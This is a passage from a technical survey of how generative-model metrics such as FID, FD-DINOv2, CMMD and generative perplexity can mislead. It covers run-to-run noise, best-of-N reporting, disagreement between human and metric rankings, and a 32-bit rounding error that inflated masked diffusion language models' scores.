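Dufour and colleagues suggest several thresholds below which a gap is inconclusive: 1.3% in their abstract, about 2% in their advice to practitioners, and 3% to 4% elsewhere in the paper. The 1.3% is the standard deviation of a single model's score, and 2% is roughly the top of the range they observed. But a comparison involves two models, and luck could have raised or lowered either score.

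If two methods are equally good and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the variances of their scores add up. The difference between the scores then has a variance of $2\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average, so 95% of the differences caused by luck alone are smaller than

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.3\% \approx 3.6\%$$

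This agrees with their highest threshold. The same calculation shows how often two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than each lower threshold.

| Gap between two single runs | Chance of a larger gap from luck alone |
|---|---|
| 1.3% | 48% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 3.6% | 5% |

A 1.3% threshold is therefore much too low for comparing two single runs, because a new method that is no better than its baseline has a 24% chance of appearing at least 1.3% better. But a gap below 3.6% doesn't prove that two methods are equal, since a real difference of 2% could easily go undetected.

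Training each method $N$ times and comparing the averages divides the threshold by $\sqrt{N}$. With five runs each, it falls from 3.6% to 1.6%. At an FID of 15, a gap of 0.1 is 0.7%, so each method would need about 30 runs before a gap that small exceeded the threshold. Few research groups have enough computing power to train a large model that many times. The experiments in *The FID Lottery* took about 100,000 hours on high-end graphics processors.

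All these figures depend on the coefficient of variation, which Dufour and colleagues measured for only one family of models on one dataset. The GANs in Lucic and colleagues' study varied much more. Their median coefficient of variation across seven methods and four datasets was just under 6%, and at 6% the threshold for two single runs would be about 17%. LSGAN had an average FID of 87.1 on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 47.5, because some of its runs failed badly.

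The best current ImageNet models have FIDs between 1 and 2, far below any that Dufour and colleagues tested, and it is unknown whether luck shifts such low scores by the same percentage. Their figure of 0.67% for models with individually tuned guidance would lower the threshold to 1.9%. In the previous section, DDT had an FID of 1.26 with guidance, compared with 1.29 for REPA. That gap of about 2.4% falls between the two thresholds, so the SiT measurements can't establish whether luck explains it.

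### Choosing the best of several scores

The thresholds above assume that nobody selected the runs for their scores. Lucic and colleagues observed that authors often report the best FID they obtained, which rewards repeated attempts. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 3 attempts beats the mean by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the best of 10 by 1.54 and the best of 25 by 1.97. With the standard deviations for SiT-B/2, the expected gains are as follows.

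| Number of attempts | FID gained by scoring new images from one network | FID gained by training new networks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

The 25 networks averaged 34.74, so the best should score about 33.88. It actually scored 33.75, which is close to that prediction.

Computing FID three times for one network and reporting the lowest value lowers the score by about 0.3%. That is small compared with the variation between training runs, but it can reverse a very close ranking if only one of the methods is scored this way. Reporting the best of ten training runs gives an advantage of nearly 2%, so a baseline with a single run would look worse even if the two methods were the same.

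Reporting only the lowest of several FIDs can change the ranking even if everyone does it. Dufour and colleagues ranked their 25 networks by the average of ten FIDs and again by the lowest of the ten, and the network with the best average didn't have the best minimum. The average better describes what a network usually produces, because the minimum depends on one favourable set of images.

Choosing a checkpoint is another way of picking the best of several scores. Lucic and colleagues computed FID every five passes through the data and kept the lowest value, which gave 20 chances in a 100-pass run on CIFAR-10 and 8 in a 40-pass run on CelebA. Every method on a dataset had the same number of chances, so the comparison was fair in this respect, but comparing one method's best checkpoint with another's last would not have been. Neighbouring checkpoints share much of their run's luck, so for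 a steadily improving model the gain is usually smaller than the table suggests. For a GAN whose quality rises and falls during training, it can be larger.

Part of the selected checkpoint's advantage comes from the particular images it generated for the test. Scoring new images generated after the choice removes this part, but not the luck of the training run. A search over 100 settings tends to pick one that is good and also had a lucky run, so Lucic and colleagues retrained their best settings 50 times. The average of the new runs doesn't include the original run's luck.

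Early checkpoints don't reliably show which run will finish best. Dufour and colleagues compared the ranking of their networks during training with the final ranking at 2 million steps, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. Across the four model sizes, the correlation was 0.39 to 0.61 at 200,000 steps and still only 0.65 to 0.81 at 1.1 million. Stopping runs that look unpromising early would therefore often discard the one that would have finished best.

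Many developers evaluate a running average of the weights instead of the weights from a single step. After each step, the average keeps a large share of its old value and adds a small share of the new weights:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow \beta\,\bar{w} + (1-\beta)\,w$$

With $\beta = 0.9999$, the average mainly reflects the last 10,000 steps or so. This smooths out random movements near the end of training, so a model with averaged weights can have an advantage over a baseline without them. Trying several averaging lengths and keeping the lowest FID again picks the best of several scores. Averaging works within one run, so it can't remove differences between runs. The SiT networks in Dufour and colleagues' experiments had averaged weights, and their FIDs still varied by 1% to 2%.

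The choice of metric also affects which models are selected. Kurach and colleagues ranked their GANs by both FID and KID, and on a set of celebrity faces the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.995. But only two of the five best models by FID were also among the five best by KID, because the top models scored so closely that small differences between the metrics changed their order.

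## Does a common protocol give the right ranking?

Evaluators can give every model the same code, sample size, settings and tuning budget and still favour one kind of model, because the metric is insensitive to some flaws. A flaw has almost no effect on FID if it barely changes the Inception features, or if it leaves their means and covariances unchanged. Both limits apply to every model, but models have different flaws, and some flaws affect FID much more than others.

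To find out whether this changes rankings, researchers need a judgement that doesn't depend on the metric, so they usually ask people to look at the images.

### Human judgements of 41 models

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, re-evaluated 41 published models, including GANs, diffusion models, transformers and VAEs. Thirteen were trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, 9 on FFHQ and 8 on LSUN Bedroom, a collection of bedroom photographs. They collected up to 100,000 images from each model, using the checkpoint and settings with the best published FID. The one exception was a second version of the diffusion model DiT with much stronger guidance.

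More than 1,000 paid participants gave about 207,000 answers. In each trial, a participant saw one image, either a training photograph or a model's output, and decided whether it was real or fake. A model's score is its error rate, the share of answers that were wrong. A higher error rate means more realistic images, and 50% would mean participants were only guessing.

The results for ImageNet are below, with each model's rank in brackets.

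| Model | Family | FID | FD-DINOv2 | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, guidance 1.5 | Diffusion | 2.80 (1) | 79.4 (1) | 29% (3) |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 (2) | 214.9 (8) | 15% (11) |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 (3) | 228.4 (9) | 21% (8) |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 (4) | 112.4 (4) | 31% (2) |
| ADM, guidance and upsampling | Diffusion | 4.75 (5) | 111.2 (3) | 27% (4=) |
| ADM, guidance | Diffusion | 5.58 (6) | 123.3 (5) | 25% (6) |
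| MaskGIT | Transformer | 5.63 (7) | 214.5 (7) | 18% (9) |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 (8) | 401.2 (11) | 16% (10) |
| RQ-Transformer | Transformer | 9.71 (9) | 304.1 (10) | 22% (7) |
| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 (10) | 203.5 (6) | 27% (4=) |
| DiT, guidance 4.0 | Diffusion | 17.24 (11) | 99.2 (2) | 33% (1) |

StyleGAN-XL has the second-best FID, but people found its images the easiest to identify as fake. ADM's FID is four times as high, yet its images fooled people almost twice as often. The six diffusion models were the top six in the human ranking. The standard errors are 1 to 2 percentage points, so neighbouring ranks are uncertain, but the gap between StyleGAN-XL and the diffusion models is much larger.

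People judged only realism, while FID also depends on variety, so a poor FID could be justified for a model whose images are realistic but repetitive. Low variety partly justifies the poor FID of DiT with guidance 4.0, whose images vary much less within each class than those of the same network at 1.5. But Stein and colleagues found that variety doesn't explain the other disagreements between FID and human judgments. For example, GigaGAN has a better FID than most of the diffusion models, although its variety within each class is much further from that of the real photographs.

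Making the FID protocol the same for every model did little to fix this. In the scores that Stein and colleagues list from the original papers, StyleGAN-XL is ahead of DiT (2.26 vs. 2.27). Recomputing the scores put DiT ahead (2.80 vs. 2.91), but the other eight ImageNet models with published scores kept their order. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, while keeping the same images and formula, changed the ranking much more. StyleGAN-XL fell from 2nd to 8th, and all six diffusion models ranked ahead of the rest, as they had when people judged the images.

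The published scores also allow a comparison of the full rankings. The next table gives the rank correlation between each distance and the human error rate. A value of 1 means the distance ranks the models exactly as people did, and a negative value means it tends to reverse their order.

| Dataset | Models | FID and people | FD-DINOv2 and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
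| ImageNet | 11 | −0.17 | 0.82 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| FFHQ | 9 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

DINOv2 features bring the ranking much closer to the human one on ImageNet and the bedrooms. On CIFAR-10, where the models range from very poor to very good, the FID ranking already matched the human one. On the FFHQ faces, neither distance matches human judgement closely, and nine models are too few to say which is better. StyleNAT, a GAN, came first there by both FID and human judgement, while FD-DINOv2 put LDM slightly ahead. Stein and colleagues recommend replacing Inception in every image metric, but their face results give little support for that.

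### How ImageNet classes affect FID

FID uses features one layer away from the Inception network's predictions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet has no class for a person or a face. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* mapped which parts of FFHQ portraits influence FID most and found that these were usually outside the face, in areas the network had classified as objects such as seat belts and bow ties.

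A generator can therefore improve its FID by producing the right proportion of images that Inception classifies as seat belts, regardless of how the faces look. To test this, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues changed only which images they kept from a trained StyleGAN2. They counted how many real portraits Inception assigned to each class, then generated images and discarded any whose class had already reached that count. On FFHQ, this lowered FID by 11%, from 5.30 to 4.70, while the same distance computed with CLIP features fell by only 0.7%.

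They then tried a stronger selection. They generated 250,000 images and weighted them to bring the weighted mean and covariance of their features as close as possible to those of the real images. They then drew 50,000 of these images, using the weights as probabilities.

| StyleGAN2 trained on | FID, random images | FID, selected images | Change in FID | Change in CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
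| FFHQ | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −4% |
| LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −11% |
| LSUN Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −11% |

The selected images showed no clear improvement, although a new model that cut FID by two-thirds would look like a breakthrough. High-weight and low-weight images contained visible defects about equally often. KID, which uses the same features, improved just as misleadingly.

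Nobody publishes scores from images selected this way, but a model can gain a similar advantage by accident. Projected GANs use a discriminator built on a network already trained to classify ImageNet. This may lead the generator to reproduce the features that FID measures. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared a Projected GAN with StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, choosing versions with similar FID and recall. The Projected GAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and its CLIP distance was much worse.

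The human study includes a similar case on LSUN Bedroom. Diffusion-Projected GAN, which is also a Projected GAN despite its name, had the best FID at 1.79, and a version of ADM had 2.20. People misjudged whether a bedroom image was real or generated 39% of the time for ADM and 15% of the time for the GAN. FD-DINOv2 also ranked ADM well ahead, with 59.6 against 547.6 for the GAN (lower is better for both metrics).

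### What means and covariances miss

FD-DINOv2 uses better features than FID but the same formula, which compares only means and covariances, so it can't detect differences that leave both unchanged either. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam et al., 2024) compared a single round cloud of artificial points with four smaller clouds that moved further apart while their overall mean and covariance stayed fixed. The formula gave zero every time, even when the four clouds no longer overlapped.

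They proposed CMMD, which compares pairs of images as KID does, but uses CLIP features and measures similarity as

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 10$$

KID measures similarity with a polynomial of degree three, so it can't distinguish two sets whose means, covariances and third-order statistics match. If the similarity function is exponential instead, the true distance is zero only when the two feature distributions are identical. This distance rose from 0 to 244.9 as the four clouds separated.

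Real image features can also be rearranged in this way. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) rearranged CIFAR-10 features into two separate groups, then restored their original mean and covariance. With 25,000 features per set, the altered features had an FID of 2.00, compared with 1.99 for a second set of real features.

Chen also produced images that looked like noise but had a better FID than real photographs. Starting from random noise, an optimiser adjusted 512 images to match the Inception mean and covariance of a reference set. Their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs that weren't in the reference set. The real photographs scored so badly because of FID's sample-size bias. The noise images mostly avoided this bias because the optimiser had fitted them directly to the reference statistics. The result shows that images can get a better FID than real photographs without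 looking realistic, but not that an ordinary generator would produce such images.

A third experiment tested which kinds of damage FID ranks correctly by severity. Chen damaged sets of 200 CIFAR-10 features mildly or severely and checked whether FID gave the more severely damaged set the worse score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Type of damage | FID correct | KID correct | ZID correct |
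|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted average | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Features unlike any real image's | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reduced variety | 27% | 64% | 100% |
| Skewed features, mean and covariance restored | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| Separate groups, mean and covariance restored | 55% | 59% | 83% |

Chen proposed ZID, which combines six statistics based on similarities between pairs of images. FID's results in the last two rows are unsurprising, because Chen removed the differences FID could have detected. FID's 27% for reduced variety is more worrying, because a generator that repeats itself has this fault. A likely reason is the sample-size bias described in the third section, which favours less varied features and would matter much less with the usual 50,000 images than with 200.

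### When better pictures have a worse FID

Jayasumana and colleagues also compared FID with human preferences for Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture over several rounds. They stopped the refinement early in one version so that its pictures would be worse. Three raters compared the two versions' pictures for each of 1,633 prompts, and the picture with at least two votes won.

| | Full Muse | Muse stopped early |
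|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

Lower is better for all three metrics, so FID and KID gave the wrong order and CMMD the right one. Extrapolating FID to an infinite sample still gave the wrong order, with 20.16 for the full version and 17.19 for the other. However, the test compared only two versions of one model, and the researchers had made them unequal on purpose. The scores were also based on prompts from COCO, a varied collection of captioned photographs, while the raters saw pictures for a different set of prompts. The result shows that FID can contradict a near-unanimous human preference, but not how often it does.

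Lee and Pak found a similar conflict with Stable Diffusion, as described in the second section. They also measured how closely the model's FID followed precision (realism) and recall (variety) as the number of sampling steps changed.

| Reference dataset | Variation in FID explained by precision | Variation in FID explained by recall |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 99% | 67% |
| CelebA-HQ | 95% | 0.1% |
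| COCO | 68% | 83% |
| Flickr30K | 31% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 69% | 95% |

FID followed precision more closely on the two face datasets and recall more closely on the three varied ones. If Muse's later rounds improve each picture but make the set less varied, that would help explain why the full version had the worse FID on COCO. But each percentage comes from only eight step counts, and precision and recall often change together.

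Lee and Pak therefore suggest using FID with uniform datasets such as FFHQ. That is reasonable for comparing settings of a single generator, which is what they tested. It is riskier for comparing different generators, because selecting FFHQ images by their ImageNet features cut FID by two-thirds without improving the faces.

### The same image files in opposite orders

Most comparisons of metrics also vary something else, such as the prompts or the number of images. *Rethinking Prediction Horizons* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by giving both feature networks identical image files.

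They studied MeanFlow, the few-step model from the fourth section. At each step, its network receives a starting time and the length of an interval, and predicts the average direction from noise to image over that interval. The standard sampler uses an interval as long as the step. They compared it with two modified samplers: Horizon, which gives the network a longer interval, and Start, which gives it a shifted starting time. Both use the same trained weights and four steps as the standard sampler. They ran all three samplers on seven separately trained CIFAR-10 networks and saved 10,000 images from each combination.

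| Sampler, average of seven networks | FID | KID × 1,000 | DINOv2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 14.21 | 5.81 | 150.7 |
| Horizon | 12.91 | 4.91 | 147.6 |
| Start | 12.39 | 3.51 | 165.4 |

On all seven networks, Start has a better FID than Horizon but a worse DINOv2 distance. Random variation in training can't explain such a consistent split. Whether Start is worth using also depends on the metric, since it improves the standard sampler's FID by 1.82 but worsens its average DINOv2 distance by 14.7.

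KID gives the same ranking as FID here, but it uses the same Inception features, so it isn't independent evidence. Together they can't establish which sampler makes better images, and Wang and colleagues don't treat either metric as decisive.

### The case for keeping FID

One argument for keeping FID is that researchers have published FID scores for nearly a decade. If the field dropped it, researchers could not compare new models with most earlier ones, at least until someone generated new images from the old models. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) lists many of FID's faults, but describes automated metrics as a reproducible baseline that is often indispensable when large human studies are impractical.

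FID is also more reliable for some jobs than for others. According to Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, a high FID is a good indicator of failed training, and FID works well for following a training run or comparing hyperparameters. They base part of this on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models. Problems arise mainly when two models' architectures or training methods differ enough that one reproduces ImageNet-related features better. This fits most of the evidence, since the clearest reversals are between GANs and diffusion models. But Muse and MeanFlow show that changing only the sampler can also cause problems.

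Different feature networks often agree on rankings, but their agreement is much stronger evidence when the networks were trained on different data and for different tasks. Lucic and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.9 between FIDs based on Inception and those based on VGG. Both networks are image classifiers trained on ImageNet, however, so they may share blind spots. In the image-selection experiment, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected FFHQ images using Inception features alone. The distance based on ResNet-50, a third ImageNet classifier, still fell by 37%, while the CLIP distance fell by only 4%.

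FID also detects some faults well. When Chen removed two of CIFAR-10's ten classes from a set of 200 features, a test based on FID detected the change in 93% of trials, compared with 85% for ZID. People who judge one image at a time would miss such a fault.

### The case for replacing it

For the best models, FID may no longer measure anything people care about. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ImageNet's real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training photographs. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or less, including the seven best in the fourth section, yet people can still tell their images from real ones. A generator that scores better than unseen real photographs has probably matched the Inception statistics rather than surpassed the photographs in realism.

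Yang and colleagues then trained generators to minimise FID directly. Estimating FID takes tens of thousands of images, but a training step produces only about a thousand, so they kept running statistics over many steps and adjusted the network through the newest images only. A one-step generator trained this way reached an FID of 0.72. When they instead minimised the Fréchet distance in newer feature spaces, the images looked better but had a worse FID.

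Some benchmarks have already replaced FID with FD-DINOv2 as their main metric. *GPIC* (2026), a large image collection with its own evaluation rules, did so because FID on ImageNet is saturated. By FD-DINOv2, every generator it tested is still further from the training data than held-out real photographs are. Other papers, such as *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026), report both distances.

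### Known failures of the newer metrics

FD-DINOv2 still uses the Fréchet formula, and Chen found that features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, can also be rearranged to score better than real ones. According to Stein and colleagues, FD-DINOv2 puts more weight on realism than on variety. The strongly guided DiT came second on it, although its recall was 0.60, compared with 0.84 for the same network at normal guidance. FD-DINOv2 also depends on the reference dataset. Lee and Pak measured how tightly each dataset's features cluster, and this explained 83% of the variation between datasets in how FD-DINOv2 responded to extra sampling steps, compared with 71% for FID.

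CMMD avoids this problem with the shape of the distribution, but it measures only what CLIP encodes, and Stein and colleagues found that CLIP concentrates on a few main objects in each picture. In *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026), CMMD's correlation with human ratings was no higher than 0.66 on one collection of generated images and 0.53 on another, while the paper's own metric reached 0.83 and 0.87. New metrics tend to score best in the papers that introduce them, so researchers with no metric of their own in the test should confirm these margins.

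A distance can also lose its value as a test once models are optimized for it. The method that brought FID down to 0.72 works with other feature networks, and a generator trained on DINOv2 features could gain the same kind of advantage on FD-DINOv2 that Projected GANs have on FID. *GPIC* strongly discourages such training and requires anyone who does it to disclose it.

Using several networks makes this harder. Yang and colleagues compute the distance in six feature spaces, divide each one by the distance for real validation photographs because the raw values differ by orders of magnitude, and average the six ratios. A result of 1 would mean that the generated images are, on average, as close to the training set as unseen real photographs. Their best model scored 1.89. But an average can still hide disagreement between networks. If two networks rank a pair of models in opposite orders, as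 with Start and Horizon, the combined ranking depends on which networks are included and their weights.

The right ranking also depends on what the images are for. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) argues that FID, KID and CMMD are poor guides for choosing images to train object detectors, because they don't measure how many objects each image contains or how large those objects are. A human realism test doesn't measure these either. A detector might learn more from slightly unrealistic street scenes with the right mix of cars and pedestrians than from perfectly realistic images of empty roads.

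None of these distances shows whether a model has copied its training data. Stein and colleagues found exact copies of training images among the CIFAR-10 images generated by most of the models they tested. They tried three metrics designed to detect copying, and none reliably distinguished copying from other faults, such as low variety. They recommend searching the training set directly for near-identical images, though that takes far more work than computing a score.

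## How did a rounding error make text diffusion models look better than they were?

In 2023 and 2024, several papers reported that masked diffusion models, a new kind of language model, could generate better text than autoregressive models of similar size. Much of this apparent lead came from the limited precision of the random numbers in the sampling code. Because the error changed the text itself, correcting it required generating new samples from the same trained weights, not just re-scoring old outputs.

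### Filling in hidden words

An autoregressive language model writes from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A masked diffusion model starts with every token hidden. At each step, its network predicts all the hidden tokens and the sampler reveals some of them, until none remain hidden. A revealed token never changes. Two well-known examples are SEDD and MDLM, whose code builds on SEDD's.

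Researchers often judge the generated text by its generative perplexity. A separate language model, usually GPT-2 Large, acts as a grader and computes how probable it finds each token given the ones before it. For a text of $L$ tokens,

$$\text{generative perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p_{\text{grader}}(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A value of 31 means the tokens were, on average, about as hard for the grader to predict as a choice among 31 equally likely ones. Lower values usually count as better because fluent text is more predictable than garbled text. Ordinary perplexity instead measures how well a model predicts real text that wasn't in its training data. This involves no sampling, so the error described here doesn't affect it.

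Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, compared SEDD and MDLM with an autoregressive model with almost the same architecture and the same training data. (This is not the Zheng group that developed the image model RAE.) With the original sampling code, the diffusion models overtook the autoregressive one at about 2,000 sampling steps, and their generative perplexity fell below 15 near 50,000 steps.

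In theory, more steps should bring the text closer to what the network has learned, so an improvement wasn't suspicious in itself. But the text was becoming repetitive. In an extreme case, a passage from SEDD was mostly the word "lane".

### Drawing a word with random numbers

The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampler has to draw one of them. Many programs use the Gumbel-max trick. For each outcome $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the program draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1, converts it into noise, and adds the noise to the logarithm of the probability. The outcome with the highest total wins:

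$$g_i = -\log(-\log u_i), \qquad \text{winner} = \arg\max_i\,(\log \pi_i + g_i)$$

With exact arithmetic, each outcome wins with its intended probability. A rare outcome has a very low $\log \pi_i$, so it needs a very large $g_i$ to win, and $g_i$ is that large only when $u_i$ is extremely close to 1. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is $1 - 2^{-24}$, or about 0.99999994, which caps $g_i$ at 16.636. With 64-bit numbers the cap is 36.737, high enough to make no practical difference.

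Suppose an outcome has a probability of one in 100 million, which has a natural logarithm of −18.421. With 32-bit numbers, the noise added to this logarithm can't exceed 16.636, so the total can't exceed −1.785. If the only other outcome has a probability of almost 1, its total is higher than −1.785 in 99.7% of draws.

Zheng and colleagues derived an exact formula for the distorted probabilities. For two outcomes, the rarer of which has probability $\pi$, it reduces to approximately

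$$\pi' = \pi\,\exp\left(-\frac{1/\pi - 2}{2^{24}}\right)$$

For an outcome with a probability of one in 100 million, the exponential factor is about 0.003, so the outcome occurs only about 0.3% as often as it should. For an outcome with a probability of one in a million, the factor is 0.94, so it occurs 94% as often as it should.

### Why more steps made it worse

Words with a probability of one in 100 million hardly matter in ordinary text, but a masked diffusion sampler can give much likelier words a probability nearly that small, because it uses a single draw to decide both whether a position stays hidden and which word to reveal. With $N$ evenly spaced steps and the usual schedule, a position should have only a $1/N$ chance of being revealed at the first step, so a word to which the network gives probability $p$ enters the draw with probability $p/N$. With 50,000 steps, a word with a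 probability of 0.1% enters the draw with a probability of two in 100 million.

The two-outcome formula, with "stay hidden" as the other outcome, gives a word's actual chance at the first step as a fraction of its intended chance.

| Network's probability for the word | Share kept with 2,048 steps | Share kept with 50,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 1% | 98.8% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 5% |
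| 0.01% | 30% | almost 0% |

At the first of 50,000 steps, a word with a probability of 10% comes up about 1,900 times as often as one with 0.1%, when it should come up 100 times as often. This resembles lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely words more likely and unlikely ones less so. The distortion fades in later steps, as the chance of revealing each remaining position rises, but the tokens already revealed stay in place and influence the rest of the text.

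The cap also changes which positions the sampler fills first. It has almost no effect on a position where the network assigns one token a probability near 100%. But if the network assigns 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.1% each, the sampler reveals that position only 5% as often as it should at the first of 50,000 steps. Predictable positions therefore tend to be filled first, which reduces variety further.

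Zheng and colleagues consider this second effect the main cause of the lost variety. Their evidence is that a new sampler, which picks a hidden position at random and then draws a word for it, works well even with 32-bit numbers. But this sampler also removes "stay hidden" from the draw, so word probabilities are no longer divided by $N$. This weakens the temperature effect too, so the test can't separate the two causes.

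Autoregressive models have no "stay hidden" outcome, and Zheng and colleagues found no notable problem with them at 32-bit precision. Using 32-bit numbers for both kinds of model lowered generative perplexity only for the diffusion models, even though it looked like a common protocol.

### The same models with 64-bit numbers

To measure variety, Zheng and colleagues computed the entropy of each text from how often each token appears. If token $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the text, the entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. A text that uses $n$ different tokens equally often has entropy $\log n$.

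They then changed only the sampling code and generated eight texts with each version, using 2,048 steps.

| Random numbers | Average entropy | Average generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
| 64-bit, capped like 32-bit | 5.12 | 28.64 |

An entropy of 5.17 corresponds to about 176 equally frequent tokens, and 5.66 to about 287. Switching to 64-bit numbers makes every part of the draw more precise, so the first two rows alone don't show that the cap is responsible. In the control (last row), imposing the 32-bit cap on 64-bit numbers brought back both the low perplexity and the low entropy. Eight texts are too few for a precise score, but the fourfold difference in perplexity is hard to attribute to chance.

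In a larger comparison, with 64 texts per setting and 64-bit sampling throughout, the diffusion models had a generative perplexity of around 100, while the autoregressive model stayed below 40. All the models now had similar entropies, between 5.60 and 5.70. The ranking reversed although the trained weights and the metric were unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues also deliberately lowered the temperature of the diffusion models, from 1.0 to as little as 0.8, while keeping the sampling accurate. This reduced both perplexity and variety, as the rounding error had, but took much less time than running tens of thousands of steps. The autoregressive model still had a clear advantage when they compared perplexity and entropy together. They acknowledge that text may favour autoregressive models because it has a natural left-to-right order.

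### Why low perplexity can be a bad sign

Once a phrase has appeared several times, the grading model assigns a higher probability to seeing it again, so repetitive text can score better than a well-written article. Von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion*. They note that the developers of MD4, another masked diffusion model, had also described how the Gumbel-max trick suppresses very rare words.

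Von Rütte and colleagues used a more precise sampler and deliberately removed every word whose probability was below a threshold, rather than relying on rounding to do so. Generative perplexity, measured with GPT-2 Large, kept falling as they raised the threshold. At one in ten million it was about 90, similar to published scores for small diffusion models. But above roughly one in 10,000 the writing deteriorated badly. At one in 1,000, a passage about a parked car kept repeating the words "vehicle", "side" and "area", yet GPT-2 Large still assigned such text an exceptionally high probability.

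They blame this partly on the grader, since small language models are prone to repetition. They switched to Gemma 2 9B, a much stronger model, and argue that a grader should be considerably more capable than the models it grades. A better grader only reduces the problem, because Gemma is also somewhat prone to repetition.

Old scores also cannot be compared with new ones when the grader changes. With Gemma as the grader, the generative perplexity of von Rütte and colleagues' larger models levelled off at around 200 as the number of steps increased. The smaller models that Zheng and colleagues graded with GPT-2 Large scored around 100. The texts also differed in length, so the lower perplexity is no reason to think that the smaller models write better.

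Entropy has a different weakness. It ignores word order, so shuffling all the words of an article makes it unreadable without changing its entropy. The two metrics should be used together because generative perplexity would detect the shuffling and entropy would detect a text that repeats one word. Even then, they may not show whether a new sampler is an improvement.

Fathi, Scholak and Noël (2025), in *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation*, developed a sampler that can replace tokens after revealing them, so the model can correct earlier mistakes. For one of their models, the sampler lowered generative perplexity from 129.5 to 44.0 and entropy from 5.50 to 5.18. Those changes look much like the effect of the 32-bit error, which lowered entropy to 5.17.

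But Fathi and colleagues also measured MAUVE, which estimates how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing (higher is better). It rose from 0.78 to 0.95, which makes a real improvement more likely, although the text did become less varied. They also plotted perplexity against entropy to show whether one model has better perplexity than another at the same level of variety.

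### How the two kinds of model compare now

The 2024 result concerns two early diffusion models with about 170 million parameters each, and newer designs have narrowed the gap. Karami and Ghodsi (2026) present a hybrid called ARMD in *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models*. They take their baseline scores from Zheng and colleagues' corrected evaluation and list entropy beside every generative perplexity.

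| Model | Generative perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive (copied score) | about 36 | 8.1 |
| SEDD (copied score) | about 106 | 8.1 |
| MDLM (copied score) | about 103 | 8.1 |
| ARMD, one token at a time | 36.5 | 7.9 |
| ARMD, four tokens at a time | 39.4 | 8.0 |

These entropies appear to be in bits, but Zheng and colleagues used natural logarithms. An entropy of 8.1 bits is about 5.6 in their units, so the texts aren't more varied than the earlier ones.

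ARMD is nearly level with the autoregressive model, though its slightly lower entropy may make it look a little better than it is. Its main advantage is speed. Generating four tokens at a time cut the average time per text from 3.51 to 0.93 seconds and raised perplexity by only 8%. But ARMD learns much like an autoregressive model. It starts training on text in its normal order, and during the best version's main training, no more than 32 of the 1,024 tokens in a sequence are ever shuffled. Its success therefore doesn't show that purely masked models have caught up with autoregressive ones.

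Results on ordinary perplexity, which sampling errors don't affect, are mixed. Von Rütte and colleagues trained a small autoregressive model and a masked diffusion model on the same amount of text, and the autoregressive model scored much better, at 16.1 against 22.3 (lower is better). On the One Billion Word benchmark, a collection of sentences, ARMD scored 22.36. Whether that beats a conventional autoregressive model depends on which copied baseline is used. Karami and Ghodsi list one at 22.83, but Fathi and colleagues list one of similar size at 22.3, very slightly better than ARMD.

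Autoregressive models still perform better for the same training compute, as the comparison by Wang, He and colleagues in the fifth section showed. There is less evidence here about larger models. Von Rütte and colleagues list published accuracy scores for two 1.1-billion-parameter models, and the masked diffusion model scores lower than the autoregressive one on four of the five tests for which both have scores.

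## Why do language models' benchmark scores change when others rerun them?

Many tests of language models have an answer key, unlike tests of image generators. MMLU, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Even so, two groups that give the same model the same questions often get different scores, because each group has to decide how to put the questions to the model and how to find an answer in its output.

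### From a question to a score

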